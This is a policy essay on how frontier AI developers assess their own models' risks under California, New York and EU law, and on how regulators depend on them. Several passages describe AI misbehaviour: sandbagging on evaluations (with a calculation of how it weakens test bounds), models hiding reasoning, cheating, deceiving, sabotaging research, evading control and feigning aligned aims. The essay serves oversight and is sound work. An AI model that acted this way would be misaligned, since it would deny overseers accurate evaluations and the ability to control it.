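# Self-assessment of risk by frontier AI developers and their duties towards regulators

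## What does it mean for a developer to assess its own model?

A company that builds one of the most capable AI models usually checks it for dangers before the public can use it. Its staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get round its safeguards. Managers then decide whether to release the model. A developer's examination of its own model's risks is called self-assessment. For some years companies did this voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California now require it, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Under all of these laws, the company still does most of the examining.

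### The models and the harms

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A single general-purpose system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft letters. Only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any time. In mid-2024 the paper named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, but the frontier moves, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

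"Most capable" is hard to measure, so legislators use the amount of computation in training instead. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps), including any later training by the developer. It also covers a company that has begun but not finished such a training run, if it intends to pass that threshold (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same two figures. The EU's AI Act sets its computation threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

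The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its risk. Schuett and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, but they accept it as a first filter. It can identify which models to examine, but the examination has to establish how dangerous they are. California's legislators acknowledged this limitation when they wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

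"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in California. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must bring this about in one of these ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
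- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in its briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition.

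The definition excludes some real harms of these systems, such as discriminatory answers and faked pornography. Read literally, it also excludes a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model as a tool, because the second item requires the absence of human oversight. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere is excluded too. A developer therefore has to assess what its model adds to what people can already find through a search engine or a library, which is harder than testing whether the model can provide a dangerous fact.

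### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The steps below are illustrative, but they follow the topics that California requires a large developer to cover in its frontier AI framework, a published document explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks.

To assess its model, a developer needs a threshold, which is a description of the ability that would count as dangerous. The description must be specific enough to test, and "help with a biological weapon" is too vague. The developer might write that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through steps that normally only specialists can complete. California allows several tiers of threshold and lets the company decide how to word each one.

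**Testing the capability.** Staff then run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do the dangerous thing. They may ask it specialist questions or have it find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. They may also give volunteers a harmless stand-in task, half of them with the model and half without, and compare the results. Much depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most the model can do. Testers can give the model tools, allow it many attempts and use a version without the training that makes it refuse. Otherwise the model may score low because it refused or because the question was badly put, even though it has the ability. A success proves that the model can do the task, but testers who fail have shown only that they could not get it to do so in the time they had.

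**Testing the safeguards.** If the model has a dangerous ability, the developer tests the measures meant to keep it from causing harm, such as refusals, conversation filters and closing suspicious accounts. Testers act as attackers and try to get past these measures. The developer also assesses its security, because a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, can run it without any of the company's filters.

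**Judging the residual risk.** Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. In principle, developers could calculate it by multiplying the number of people who will try to cause harm with the model by the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, the chance that this person then succeeds where they would have failed without the model, and the size of the harm. Nobody has good figures for most of these terms. Developers can instead argue in words that the model falls short of the threshold, or that it crosses the threshold but the safeguards work. A safety case is such an argument set out in full, with evidence for each claim.

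After the assessment, managers decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, offer it only to selected customers, or hold it back. California's list also covers extensive use inside the company, since a model that can escape its developer's control could do so there months before any customer sees it.

**Reporting.** The developer publishes a summary of the assessment, often in a "system card", the document that accompanies a new model. It sends summaries about internal use to the state in confidence. If it changes the model substantially, it must publish a new report.

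The same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. California's statute specifies the harms and topics a developer must address, but it sets no threshold. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

### Self-regulation, legal duty and audit

Self-assessment differs from self-regulation, in which the company or its industry also writes the standard and enforces it. If a developer promises on its website to test for biological risks and then skips the test, it has broken its own policy, and the consequence is embarrassment. If a statute requires the test, or requires the company to follow its published policy, skipping the test can lead to a financial penalty. An audit differs from self-assessment because an outsider examines the model or the company's records and reaches its own conclusion.

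Existing laws mix these. A large developer in California writes its own framework, which looks like self-regulation, but the law then requires the developer to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, and the developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois's law adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its framework, but that doesn't show the framework was any good.

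Schuett and colleagues give several reasons why governments should not rely on self-regulation. Competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. Much of the cost of a disaster would fall on other people, and it could exceed what the developer could pay. They add that democratic governments should have a say in a technology with large effects on society. A legal duty to self-assess removes none of these problems. It penalizes neglect and false reporting, and relies on the company's good faith for much of the rest. Legislators knew this. The text that the New York State Senate publishes contains a finding, almost identical in wording to California's, that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

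The statutes grew out of voluntary commitments by developers. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments at the White House that included security testing of their models before release. That autumn President Biden's executive order on AI added federal reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. The EU passed its AI Act in the same month. California's legislature passed a first, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and was the first frontier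 AI safety statute in the United States. The legislators said it was needed because the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026.

### Rules, principles and management

A legislator who wants developers to assess their models can write the duty in different ways. The simplest is a specific rule. On the roads, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule; for AI, Schuett and colleagues suggest a requirement to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before its release. A tighter version would prescribe the test protocol as well. Their example of how far rules can go is the American guidance on biosafety in laboratories, which reaches down to the position of the sinks for washing hands. (Anthropic modelled the "AI Safety Levels"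 in its own voluntary policy on the biosafety levels in that guidance.)

With rules, a company knows what it must do, and an inspector can easily check whether it has done it. But whoever drafts a rule must already know what good behaviour is, and in a young field that knowledge may be out of date within a year. Rules can also encourage box-ticking or even cheating. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected the official test and limited their emissions only while it lasted.

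The opposite choice is to set a general principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed" or, for AI, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". The company works out what this requires, and the regulator judges afterwards whether it did enough. A principle stays useful as technology changes, and it leaves those most likely to have the expertise to find the right measures. But it is vaguer for the company and more expensive to enforce, since each case requires a judgement, and each side can end up leaving responsibility to the other.

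Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify its own risks, choose measures to address them, document both and carry out the measures. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described it in a 2003 article subtitled "Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals". Schuett and colleagues list the term among several other names for principle-based regulation, but note that some scholars see real differences. The distinction is worth keeping for frontier AI. A principle alone requires a safe model but no paperwork, whereas California's framework duty requires a company to write a document covering set topics and follow it, without stating how safe the model must be. An inspector can check whether the company wrote the document, covered the topics and followed what it wrote, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The drawback is that a company can write an undemanding plan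 and follow it perfectly.

Most statutes combine the forms. California's framework duty is management-based, but its 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident is a rule. Schuett and colleagues, writing before either state had legislated, advised governments to begin mostly with principles and move towards rules as knowledge grew. Their advice depended on regulators and third parties closely watching how companies applied the principles, and on governments urgently building up expertise. They also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so a government that adopted flexible duties without that oversight would be following only part of their advice.

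### The public bodies

Five public bodies recur in discussions of frontier AI. They receive assessments or test models themselves, and their legal standing differs a great deal.

- **California's Office of Emergency Services**, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. It cannot block a release, and it is the state's Attorney General who goes to court for penalties.
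- **New York's DIGIT**, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, sits inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make rules and enforce them as broad. The largest penalties are again for the Attorney General to seek, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported.
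- **The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. Through it the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines.
- **The UK AI Security Institute**, which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, is a government research body that tests models, often before release. No statute gives it powers over developers.
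- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** belongs to the Department of Commerce and was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It too tests models under voluntary agreements.

The British and American institutes may examine a model more closely than either state office does, but they can do so only if the developer chooses to invite them.

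## Why do regulators depend on developers to assess the risks?

Outside testers need the developer's invitation because almost everything worth examining is inside the company. The usual argument for leaving most of the assessment to developers is that they have the material and the specialists, testing is expensive, and models change faster than anyone can write rules for them. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and even together they do not show that developers should make the final judgment.

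### The argument, claim by claim

A developer controls the model's weights, its training records, the logs of how employees use it, and any unreleased models. Outsiders get the finished product, with its refusals and filters switched on. They can learn something about that product by testing it, but very little about the unprotected version that a thief could run, or about the model the company plans to release next.

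*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) points out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model and go unnoticed, and that new techniques can add more after release. It therefore calls for regulators to have "visibility" into development through disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection. Although three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the paper concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. Commercial secrecy also limits what regulators know. According to IFP, an American think tank, companies hide much of what they know about frontier capabilities from their competitors, and what becomes public tends to circulate among experts without reaching government agencies.

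The claim about specialists is also strong. Schuett and colleagues observe that developers employ many of the leading researchers in AI safety, pay them far more than other research institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to models. They also note that many safety practices started in companies, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which they credit to OpenAI. But specialists can change employers. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper they cite for this method, was CAISI's head of AI safety by July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

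Testing takes a lot of skilled time, but computing power is a smaller obstacle. Eliciting a model's abilities takes repeated experiments. IFP explains that testers then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was faulty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a legislative proposal by OpenAI, notes that testers only have to run a finished model, which is cheap compared with training one. Khan expects the money to go mainly on scarce experts and on secure facilities for classified work. Similarly, IFP estimates that computing would make up roughly $6 million of an $84 million budget for a fully equipped CAISI.

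Models change faster than rules. The computation thresholds in current laws made sense while larger training runs were the main way to make models more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were starting to gain capability by having models reason for longer when answering questions, which a threshold for training computation does not measure. Caputo also thought that larger training runs might be reaching their limits. Other researchers disputed this, but his point about the thresholds does not depend on it. The wording of the EU's AI Act may also become outdated, because it covers "models" while more of the risk may come to lie in agents, systems that use a model to carry out a series of actions.

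Agencies can be as slow to adapt as statutes. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had been warning of this for more than a year, but IFP reports that the White House still had to put together a task force in the days after the release, and that weeks later the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure had no access to Mythos.

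If all four claims are true, developers have to do much of the testing and share what they learn. That does not mean a regulator should accept their interpretation of the results, because the company that knows most about a model also wants to sell it.

### Access and expertise

A regulator may depend on a developer because it cannot get the evidence or because it cannot interpret it, and these two problems need different remedies.

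A legislature can give regulators the access they lack by passing a statute, as the EU has largely done. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could go further by requiring a safety case before each new frontier system goes into use, and even by having some officials work permanently in developers' offices. The United States has gained some of the same access through voluntary agreements. In May, Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is good, but the companies can withdraw it whenever they want.

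Regulators can obtain a developer's records faster than they can gain the expertise to interpret them. Suppose a new law obliges a developer to hand over every record of its tests for biological risk. The regulator could have the files within a week. If they show that the model scored low, someone has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. That takes a person who has run such tests and knows what a poor attempt looks like. Without such a person, the regulator has the same evidence as the company but still depends on the company to explain what it means, and may not know which other files to ask for.

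Governments know some things that developers don't. They have classified intelligence, and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons who could judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker. Khan accepts that these are valuable but points out that American agencies cannot easily use them to test models. CAISI's staff would need security clearances, and other departments would need a working system for sending it people and data. So the shortage of expertise is partly a failure to bring together experts the government already employs.

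### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin mostly with principles, described in the previous section, was for a regulator short of both information and skill. They set out seven assumptions, which support different parts of their recommendations.

| Assumption | What it supports | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Flexible duties, measures that depend on test results, and wide discretion for regulators | Legislators could name the dangers and set limits in advance |
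| Many safety practices are still new | Principles instead of prescribed methods | Rules could require the methods that work |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Leaving the choice of measures to them | Universities or public laboratories could develop the measures, and rules could impose them |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Close oversight by regulators and third parties | Lighter oversight would be enough |
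| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Making developers find the measures, giving regulators powers to obtain information, and building public expertise | Regulators could write detailed rules themselves |
| Regulators judge company practice better than they write detailed rules | Principles, with case-by-case review | Review would become a formality, and simple rules might be safer |
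| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Principles, despite their vagueness | Companies would need to know in advance what is enough |

Schuett and colleagues say that relying more heavily on rules might be better if any assumption is in doubt, but they do not discuss each failure separately. This approach would suit a world where adequate safety measures exist and legislators can describe them, other bodies can innovate as well as the companies do, and there is a strong need for legal certainty. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. The remaining entries in the last column are inferences.

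The assumption about incentives supports oversight more clearly than it supports principles. As Schuett and colleagues concede, a company that puts profit first may abuse the freedom a principle allows, but it may also look for ways round a rule. The assumption about legal uncertainty has held up fairly well, since a handful of very rich companies can afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty, but it would not hold for a small firm.

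The claim is that regulators with little expertise can still judge a developer's practice, because judging a practice is easier than specifying one. A building inspector, for example, can see that a wall is cracked without being able to design the building. Schuett and colleagues expected regulators to have some of the necessary skill already or to acquire it soon, and to call in independent specialists for the rest.

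This is plausible, but a regulator may be able to do neither. If nobody on its staff can tell a good safety case from a bad one, a duty to be "safe and secure" means whatever the developer decides it means, and the result is close to self-regulation. Crude rules might then protect the public better. Schuett and colleagues mention a limit on the computation that a developer may use to train a model, which a regulator with few specialists could at least check. A real drawback is that such a limit would also stop some harmless models.

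American nuclear regulation took the opposite route to the one they recommend, starting with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and moving towards principles later. A country that already has the experts can work in that order. Whether this is possible for frontier AI depends on how many experts public bodies now have.

### Money, staff and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best equipped. It says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

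CAISI has far less money than the UK institute. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Its share of a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. Using that total, Transformer calculates that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) uses the $10 million alone and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The same report, from November, says the center had no permanent director and had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

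IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by officials of CAISI's parent institute. That would pay for the basic evaluations and standards but not the full plan. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million.

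Pay may be harder to fix than the total. IFP assumes an average technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, so CAISI would need special authority to pay senior researchers more. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty". OpenAI has proposed quicker hiring procedures, but Khan doubts they would solve the problem because they don't narrow the pay gap.

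The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five bodies but a fairly small team to use them. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, but that only a little over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast reports that recruitment in 2026 will bring the office's total to about 165. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, about four times the safety unit's present staff.

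Money is only one of the things that slow hiring in Brussels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that when the office had just over 125 staff, it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, whose job was to evaluate general-purpose models. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December.

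California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT mainly receive what developers file, so they could do without a testing laboratory, but they need staff who can recognise a weak assessment. Without such staff, an office can check the paperwork but can't judge whether the conclusions are sound.

These figures support the assumption that regulators have limited expertise, but give less support to the hope that regulators would soon be able to judge company practice well. Two years after Schuett and colleagues called for urgent investment, only Britain had invested on anything like the scale they had in mind, and the British institute is not a regulator.

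### What the UK institute can find

Britain therefore offers the best test of how far a public body can assess these models itself. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Both companies test their own models at length, so their staff had presumably missed these flaws, or at least had not reached them yet. The evidence is also somewhat more credible because it comes from the developers, who had little reason to flatter an outside tester.

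A public body with enough money and good staff can find things that the companies did not. The strong version of the argument for dependence, that only developers can test these models properly, is therefore false.

Neither document lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. The difference in budgets is probably part of the reason. A lack of skill seems less likely, since Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But CAISI can also test in classified settings and may have reported flaws privately, and since June 2026 the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments. Comparing two institutes across two documents cannot separate these causes.

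Finding a flaw in a safeguard is also one of the easier things to do from outside, because a single successful attack is enough to prove it exists. But to judge the residual risk, an assessor would want records of how many users try to misuse the model, how often the filters catch them, and how the company uses the model internally. Only the developer has those records, and no British law requires it to give them to the institute.

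The institute needs people from the industry as well as the developer's consent. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* while there. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Britain's other new projects also rely on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the government's new biosecurity work up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

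Regulators would still depend on developers for access, records and recruits, but this weaker dependence is much easier to manage than relying on developers' conclusions. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and argues that this is few enough for a government to carry out the assessments itself. It would have to test many versions of many models, but it would not need thousands of inspectors.

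### Compulsory tests and deadlines

If government testing were compulsory, regulators would not need developers' consent, but they would still need enough people to do the testing. Under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, for example, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a fixed period. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it ran out of time for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

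If an agency has three teams, each team needs four weeks to test a model, and the legal limit is 30 days, the agency can properly test only three of five models submitted in the same month. It can let the other two be released untested, which the law allows, or give all five a less thorough test. The second option may be more dangerous, since customers would believe that the government had examined the models. Developers would not need to plan this, because rivals in a race tend to release their models close together, which would leave the agency with the least time for each.

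The deadline is defensible because without one, an underfunded or hostile agency could hold up a product indefinitely by doing nothing. MeriTalk reports that a House bill of November 2026 has a similar escape clause after a 30-day review and one possible extension, although developers would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before release. Khan would prefer either to match the agency's funding to the number of models it has to test, or to have a missed deadline bring a short extension instead of automatic permission.

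## What could a duty of self-assessment require?

A statute could require only that developers assess the risks of their models, or it could also set out the steps: name the risks, set thresholds, test the model, test the safeguards, examine internal use, judge the residual risk, have a named person sign the assessment, repeat the work when something changes, and keep records that an inspector can read. A legislature can make each step weak or demanding. If all of them are weak, a developer can complete every step and learn very little about its model.

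### The list of risks

A weak duty lets each developer choose which dangers to assess, and a company is unlikely to find a danger it doesn't look for. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which shows how much their lists of dangers differ. OpenAI's policy covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Cohere's listed malware and discriminatory outputs but no weapons of mass destruction. Some companies have since rewritten their policies, but they remain free to choose what goes in them.

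Under a demanding duty, the statute would list the risk areas that developers must assess. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names five: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The regulator could add areas but not remove any.

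A fixed list still omits any danger that legislators did not think of, so developers would also have to search for others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what software they connect it to. It also found that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. The review classes this as a failure to apply what experts already agree on, rather than as a lack of an agreed method or a conflict between AI practice and established risk management. This suggests that a legal duty would help even before the methods improve.

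### Thresholds fixed before testing

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contained capability thresholds, and some thresholds were much more precise than others. The technology company G42 wrote that it would act when a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That wording specifies the user, the task and the point of comparison, but not what test result would count as meaningful help.

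The demanding version would also require the developer to write down, before anyone runs the test, what result would cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is "significant help to a novice", and volunteers with the model complete 40% more of a laboratory task than volunteers without it. Managers who have already announced a release date can decide that 40% is not significant, but they could not do so if the company had set the threshold at 25% a month earlier. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits them to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

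Even a precise capability threshold does not indicate how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues contrast such thresholds with those used in older industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Engineers can check a design against such figures because decades of data connect part failures to the chance of an accident. Nobody has comparable data connecting a model's score on a virology test to the chance of an epidemic. Some researchers propose thresholds based on detailed scenarios and estimated probabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues still consider the link between thresholds and actual harm an open problem.

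### Tests with stated elicitation

If the law requires only that a developer evaluate its model, a set of multiple-choice questions might be enough to comply. ARI's blueprint would require the developer to explain how it tests for each risk and why those tests are sufficient. It could not do this properly without describing how it elicits the model's capabilities. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, only seven covered elicitation, while nine specified when or how often the company would run its tests.

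Legislators could go further and prescribe the elicitation method, but Schuett and colleagues advise against it. They would keep testing requirements abstract even in voluntary technical standards, which normally contain the most detail. The best way to bring out a model's abilities can differ a great deal between models, and the developer's staff know most about what works on theirs. This is a good reason to let developers choose the method, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a developer made little effort. The developer should therefore at least have to record what it tried.

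### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose the dangerous task is to break into a simulated company network. Testers give the model 30 independent runs and it fails every time. If the developer reported a success rate of 0%, it would be claiming more than the test supports.

If the model's true chance of success on each run is *p*, the chance that it fails all 30 is (1 − *p*)^30. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

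(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

A model with a success rate above 9.5% would fail all 30 runs less than one time in twenty. To conclude that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 9.5%, the testers would also need an estimate of how likely each rate was before they began.

The people deciding on a release can infer that, under the conditions of the test, the model probably succeeds less than one time in ten. If the company had set its threshold beforehand at success in half of all runs, the model is well below it. But they can't infer that the model is unable to do the task, because a model that succeeds once in 50 tries would still have about a 55% chance of failing 30 in a row. An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 9.5%, ten independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, so a rate that looks low in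 a report may be high enough for an attacker to use.

More runs would lower the bound, but slowly. It takes 299 runs without a success to bring it down to 1%, and almost 3,000 to reach 0.1%. That may be feasible when each run takes a few minutes and a computer can mark the result, but it is much harder when each run takes hours and an expert has to read what the model did.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a faulty tool stopped the model at the same point every time, the 30 runs would provide little more information than one. A reader could detect this from the logs but not from the count alone.

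**Weak elicitation.** The bound applies only to the model as the testers set it up. A model might succeed in 2% of runs with basic tools and in 40% with better software and hints from an expert. Thirty runs with the basic tools would probably all fail, and the 9.5% bound would then be correct for the basic set-up but far too low for the better one. Running the basic test 3,000 times would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the success rate with basic tools. After release, users may have months to find the better set-up.

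**Recognising the test.** A model may also notice that it is being tested and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that any argument that a model lacks an ability has to allow for this. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share *r* of the runs, deliberately fails those, and tries its best in the others. The testers then see successes at a rate of *p* × (1 − *r*), and their 30 failures put an upper bound of 9.5% on that product. The bound on *p*, the model's real success rate, is therefore 9.5% divided by (1 − *r*). It rises to 19% if the model recognises half the runs, and to 95% if it recognises nine in ten, in which case the test provides almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

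The testers usually don't know *r*. They can look for signs of it. Anthropic, for example, checked for sandbagging as part of a 24-hour review before it let its staff use its Mythos Preview model. But a model that can recognise an ordinary test might also recognise a check for sandbagging.

A release decision should therefore treat the 9.5% figure as the best case. An honest report would give the number of runs, the bound, the elicitation methods and any evidence about whether the model recognised it was being tested. It might also describe the failures, since a model that completed nine of the ten stages in most runs is more worrying than one that never got past the first.

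### Tests of safeguards

A weak duty to assess safeguards would require only a list of the measures in place. A demanding one would require skilled people to attack all the measures together, and the developer to report how often the attacks succeeded. This rate matters because users make so many requests. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests still lets through 100 out of every 10,000.

Results also go out of date as attackers invent new techniques, so a developer would have to repeat the attacks after release. It would need a separate test of how well it protects the model's weights against theft.

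Safeguard tests share a weakness with capability tests. Both give a reassuring result when testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability or break through a defence, so testers who try less hard make the model look safer. A duty to report test results therefore needs to come with a duty to report how much effort the testers made.

A demanding law would also set out in advance what happens when safeguards prove inadequate. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. ARI would require such conditions in every framework. It would also require work on a model to stop while the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough.

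### Internal use

Developers use their best models themselves before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Models used inside a company may have access to its code, training systems and even the weights of other models. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

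A weak duty would require a paragraph on how the company manages such risks. The IAPS guide describes a demanding version, designed to fit the laws of California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice, though it goes beyond them in several respects. It covers two "threat vectors": models that take harmful actions on their own initiative, and insiders (employees or contractors) who misuse or steal a model. Either could sabotage the company's research, use the model's abilities to cause a catastrophe directly, or copy the model's weights and take them outside the company. The guide leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code that a model writes because a task is too hard for it, although these could also do damage.

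For each source of danger, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity. This table gives some of the evidence that Delaney and colleagues want.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaving model** | Scores on hard software and research tasks; the share of the company's own programming tasks it can do; its ability to hide its reasoning | Its behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cases where it cheated on a task; signs of deception in its internal workings | What it may change without permission; how much of its code staff use without human review; how many known bad actions the monitors catch |
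| **Insider** | How much more the internal model helps with a weapon than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; breaches of security rules; the number of people flagged as a concern | How many people have each level of access; whether the company logs what they do; whether sensitive actions need several people's approval |

Serious harm requires all three factors, so a developer could in principle show that a model is safe by ruling out any one of them. The guide still calls for evidence on all three, in case one argument fails.

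An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm will fail sooner or later as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. Anthropic, for example, has deliberately trained models to sabotage or deceive, to see whether its monitoring would catch them. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most, because a very capable model in wide use will have both the means and the opportunity. Developers may therefore come to depend most on arguments about motive, which is the factor they understand least and is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims.

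Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its security did not yet protect against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Because details of such gaps would help a thief, the guide recommends sending the insider section to regulators in a confidential annex. The public would then have to rely on the regulators' ability to assess that section.

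### Residual risk and the safety case

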